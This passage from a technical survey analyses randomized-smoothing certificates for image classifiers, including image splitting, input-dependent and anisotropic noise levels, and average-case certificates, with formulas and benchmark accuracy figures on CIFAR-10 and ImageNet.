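Xia and colleagues keep all the pixels but divide them between two smaller images. In each 2×2 block, the two pixels on one diagonal go to the first image and the other two go to the second. A separate classifier labels noisy copies of each half, and the method returns the class with the largest sum of probabilities. If the two confidence factors are z₁ and z₂, the certified l_2 radius is

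σ(z₁ + z₂)/√2.

When both equal z, this is √2 times the ordinary radius σz, because the smallest successful attack has to shift both halves, and a perturbation of l_2 norm r shifts each by only r/√2.

At equal noise per pixel, the paper's upper bound of about 7.1σ is also √2 times the 5σ for the whole image. For every p ≥ 2, the method therefore reduces the required σ by a factor of √2 at the same vote share but doesn't change the scaling exponent.

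When neighbouring pixels are equal, ordinary smoothing can achieve the same improvement by averaging pairs of neighbours, one from each half. Splitting the image therefore relies on the same redundancy as averaging blocks of pixels.

A trained network may not fully use this redundancy on its own, and the split helps in experiments. Xia and colleagues compared ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25 and 0.50 with the split version at σ = 0.18 and 0.36, respectively, so that the radii are nearly equal at equal vote shares. The results below are for plain noise training.

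| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | l_2 radius 0.5 | l_2 radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Whole image | 76.2% | 42.4% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two halves | 83.4% | 50.2% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet | Whole image | 67.0% | 48.4% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | Two halves | 70.6% | 52.0% | 25.4% |

The gains are largest at small radii. The cost is a second classifier and a second set of noisy copies.

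Xia and colleagues report their largest gains with diffusion denoisers, 10.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet at radius 0.5, but their theorem does not cover that version. They recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, arguing that a perturbation aimed at the classifier hardly affects the denoiser. The proof requires each classifier's output to depend on only one half, but after joint denoising, a change to either half can affect both outputs. The standard argument then gives only σ(z₁ + z₂)/2, without the factor of √2.

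### A different noise level for each input

Images near a decision boundary do better with little noise, while images far from it could be certified at larger radii with more noise. Smoothing schemes can let σ depend on the input, but the lower bound of Yang and colleagues still applies to them. Input-dependent σ also creates a new problem, which Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) analysed.

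The standard proof compares two Gaussians with the same σ, one centered at x and the other at x + v. If σ changes between x and x + v, the Gaussians differ in spread as well as position. In high dimension, a classifier can detect even a tiny difference in σ, because the length of the noise vector varies little relative to its average.

Suppose the noise level σ is slightly lower at the perturbed image x + v than at x. The worst-case base classifier returns the runner-up for the shortest noise vectors and the top class for the rest. At p_A = 0.9, the runner-up gets the shortest 10% of the vectors at x. Once σ falls by a fraction of about z/√(2d), more than half of the vectors at x + v are that short, so the smoothed classifier's answer can change even if v is almost zero. This drop in σ is 1.6% for CIFAR-10 and 0.23% for ImageNet.

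Súkeník and colleagues prove slightly looser limits for any pair of inputs. At p_A = 0.999, no certificate for one CIFAR-10 image can cover another if the lower of their two noise levels is less than 95.3% of the higher. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%. Adapting σ to the input therefore also becomes more restricted as the dimension d grows, because the permitted variation in σ shrinks as 1/√d.

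They also designed a valid scheme within these limits. It sets σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, σ changes by at most about 1% per unit of l_2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the scheme softened the sudden drop in certified accuracy at the sampling cap for σ of 0.12 and 0.25, but it did not significantly change clean accuracy. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

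Sun and colleagues avoid the penalty by certifying that σ does not change near the image. Their method has two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. Its own certificate gives a radius within which the choice stays the same.
2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image with the chosen σ, which gives another certified radius.

The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the certificates' failure probabilities add. Sun and colleagues attribute the greater freedom to a proof based on how fast the class probabilities can change rather than on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But the essential difference is that σ is constant throughout the certified ball. The analysis of Súkeník and colleagues also reduces to the usual half-space when the two noise levels are equal.

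Both stages are ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so each must satisfy the original scaling law. The method changes neither the exponent nor the constant. Its advantage is that a single system performs reasonably at both small and large radii. After fine-tuning, it certifies 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at radius 1.75. Without fine-tuning, the system certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.75 with σ = 0.25, or 32.2% and 7.3% with σ = 1.00.

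On ImageNet, a fixed σ is still better at each radius tested. With σ = 0.50, the fixed system certifies 52.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 48.0% for the adaptive one, and with σ = 1.00 it certifies 24.0% at radius 2.0, compared with 17.0%. The extra stage adds about 60% to the computing time.

### A different noise level for each coordinate

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) proves that when each coordinate has its own noise level σ_i, the l_2 radius is z times the smallest σ_i. An adversary can put the whole perturbation on the least noisy coordinate, so extra noise elsewhere does not increase the radius.

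For l_∞ the adversary may change each coordinate by only ε, and a better formula is available. The condition that √(Σ(v_i/σ_i)²) stays below z gives an l_∞ radius of

z/√(Σ1/σ_i²).

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* instead uses the smallest σ_i times z/√d as the radius, which is valid but can be much too low. Suppose the relevant object always occupies the same 32×32 pixels of a 224×224 image, and σ_i is 0.5 on those pixels and 10 elsewhere. At p_A = 0.9, the exact radius is 2.8/255, but the rule based on the smallest σ_i gives 0.42/255, the same as if σ_i were 0.5 everywhere.

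In this example, nearly the whole sum comes from the 3,072 coordinates with low noise. If only k coordinates have low noise and the classifier can do without the others, √k replaces √d in the scaling law. Uneven noise can therefore change the exponent if k grows more slowly than d, which is the same assumption that a projection keeping k pixel values requires. The low-noise coordinates must also be known in advance or found by a certified procedure. According to Sun and colleagues, the two-stage l_∞ method of Lyu and colleagues has to split a fixed noise budget to adapt.

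*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* tests three ways of choosing the noise in its UCAN framework:

- a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image;
- one pattern learned for the whole dataset;
- a separate pattern for each image, which a small network computes along with an offset to the mean of the noise.

The first two have valid certificates but add little to the certified radius, and the fixed patterns reduce it on CIFAR-10. They do better on a measure that multiplies the isotropic radius by the geometric mean of the noise scales. This measure reflects the volume of the certified region, so it can be large even when an adversary has an easy direction to attack.

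The third choice accounts for the headline results, including 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ radius of 8/255. These figures are not guarantees for a deployed classifier. The certificate assumes that the noise pattern is computed from the clean image x and stays fixed for every perturbed image x + v. But a deployed classifier receives only x + v, and the paper's prediction procedure computes the pattern from that input, so the perturbation can change the noise.

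Such a certificate can be misleading, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the noise network classifies the image with no protection against attacks, then adds an offset so large that the base classifier can recover the answer from it. The vote is unanimous even at a huge σ, so the certified radius is also huge. But a small perturbation that fools the noise network changes the offset and therefore the final answer. The paper does report that its network produces large offsets to compensate for high noise.

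None of these patterns removes the factor of 1/√d from the paper's l_∞ formula for Gaussian noise. The paper also lists a certificate for noise with a density proportional to exp(−‖η‖_∞/λ). Its l_∞ radius is λ·ln(1/(2(1−p_A))), which has no explicit factor of d. At a fixed noise level σ, this radius still shrinks as 1/d in high dimension, faster than for Gaussian noise, because λ is about √3σ/d.

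### Guarantees that hold on average

The remaining option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose certificates that may be wrong for some inputs, as long as the average rate of false approvals stays below a chosen limit, usually 5%. A false approval occurs when the procedure approves an answer that a perturbation has changed.

Their main version works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled clean images from the same source as the future inputs, and run the ordinary smoothing certificate on each.
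2. Add one noise vector to each image and record the network's confidence in its answer.
3. Choose a confidence threshold that approves few of the images without an ordinary certificate. The permitted share is below 5%, to allow for perturbations of future inputs.
4. For a new image, add one noise vector and approve the answer if the confidence exceeds the threshold.

A majority vote over 50 noisy copies determines the label, so each image takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, a ResNet-50 keeps 48.5% certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing. At radius 0.5, the figures are 28.0% and 47.6%. These radii correspond to l_∞ radii of only 0.09/255 and 0.33/255.

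The method saves computation, but it does not reduce the noise. The correction in step 3 uses the same Gaussian formula as the ordinary certificate. For an l_2 radius r, it lowers the permitted share from 5% to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 this is 0.4%. The calibration rule also adds one hypothetical false approval to the count, so with 500 images the share can never be below 1/501, or about 0.2%. This limits r to 1.23σ, or 0.62 at σ = 0.5, which explains why the main version has no result at radius 0.75 in the paper's tables. For an l_p budget with p ≥ 2, the requirement is

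σ ≥ ε·d^(1/2−1/p)/1.23.

The exponent is the same as before, and the constant is slightly worse than for an ordinary certificate at p_A = 0.9. A larger calibration set or more noisy copies per calibration image can extend the radius. With 20,000 copies per calibration image, a vision transformer behind a diffusion denoiser has 38.9% of its answers approved at radius 0.75. But the share of correct approvals still cannot exceed the share that the ordinary certificate approves.

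The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. In the ImageNet test at radius 0.14, the procedure approves 56% of inputs, so the guarantee allows up to about 9% of approvals to be false, although the measured rate was lower. The rate can be higher for some classes than for others. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary perturbs images from the usual distribution and does not choose which images the system receives.
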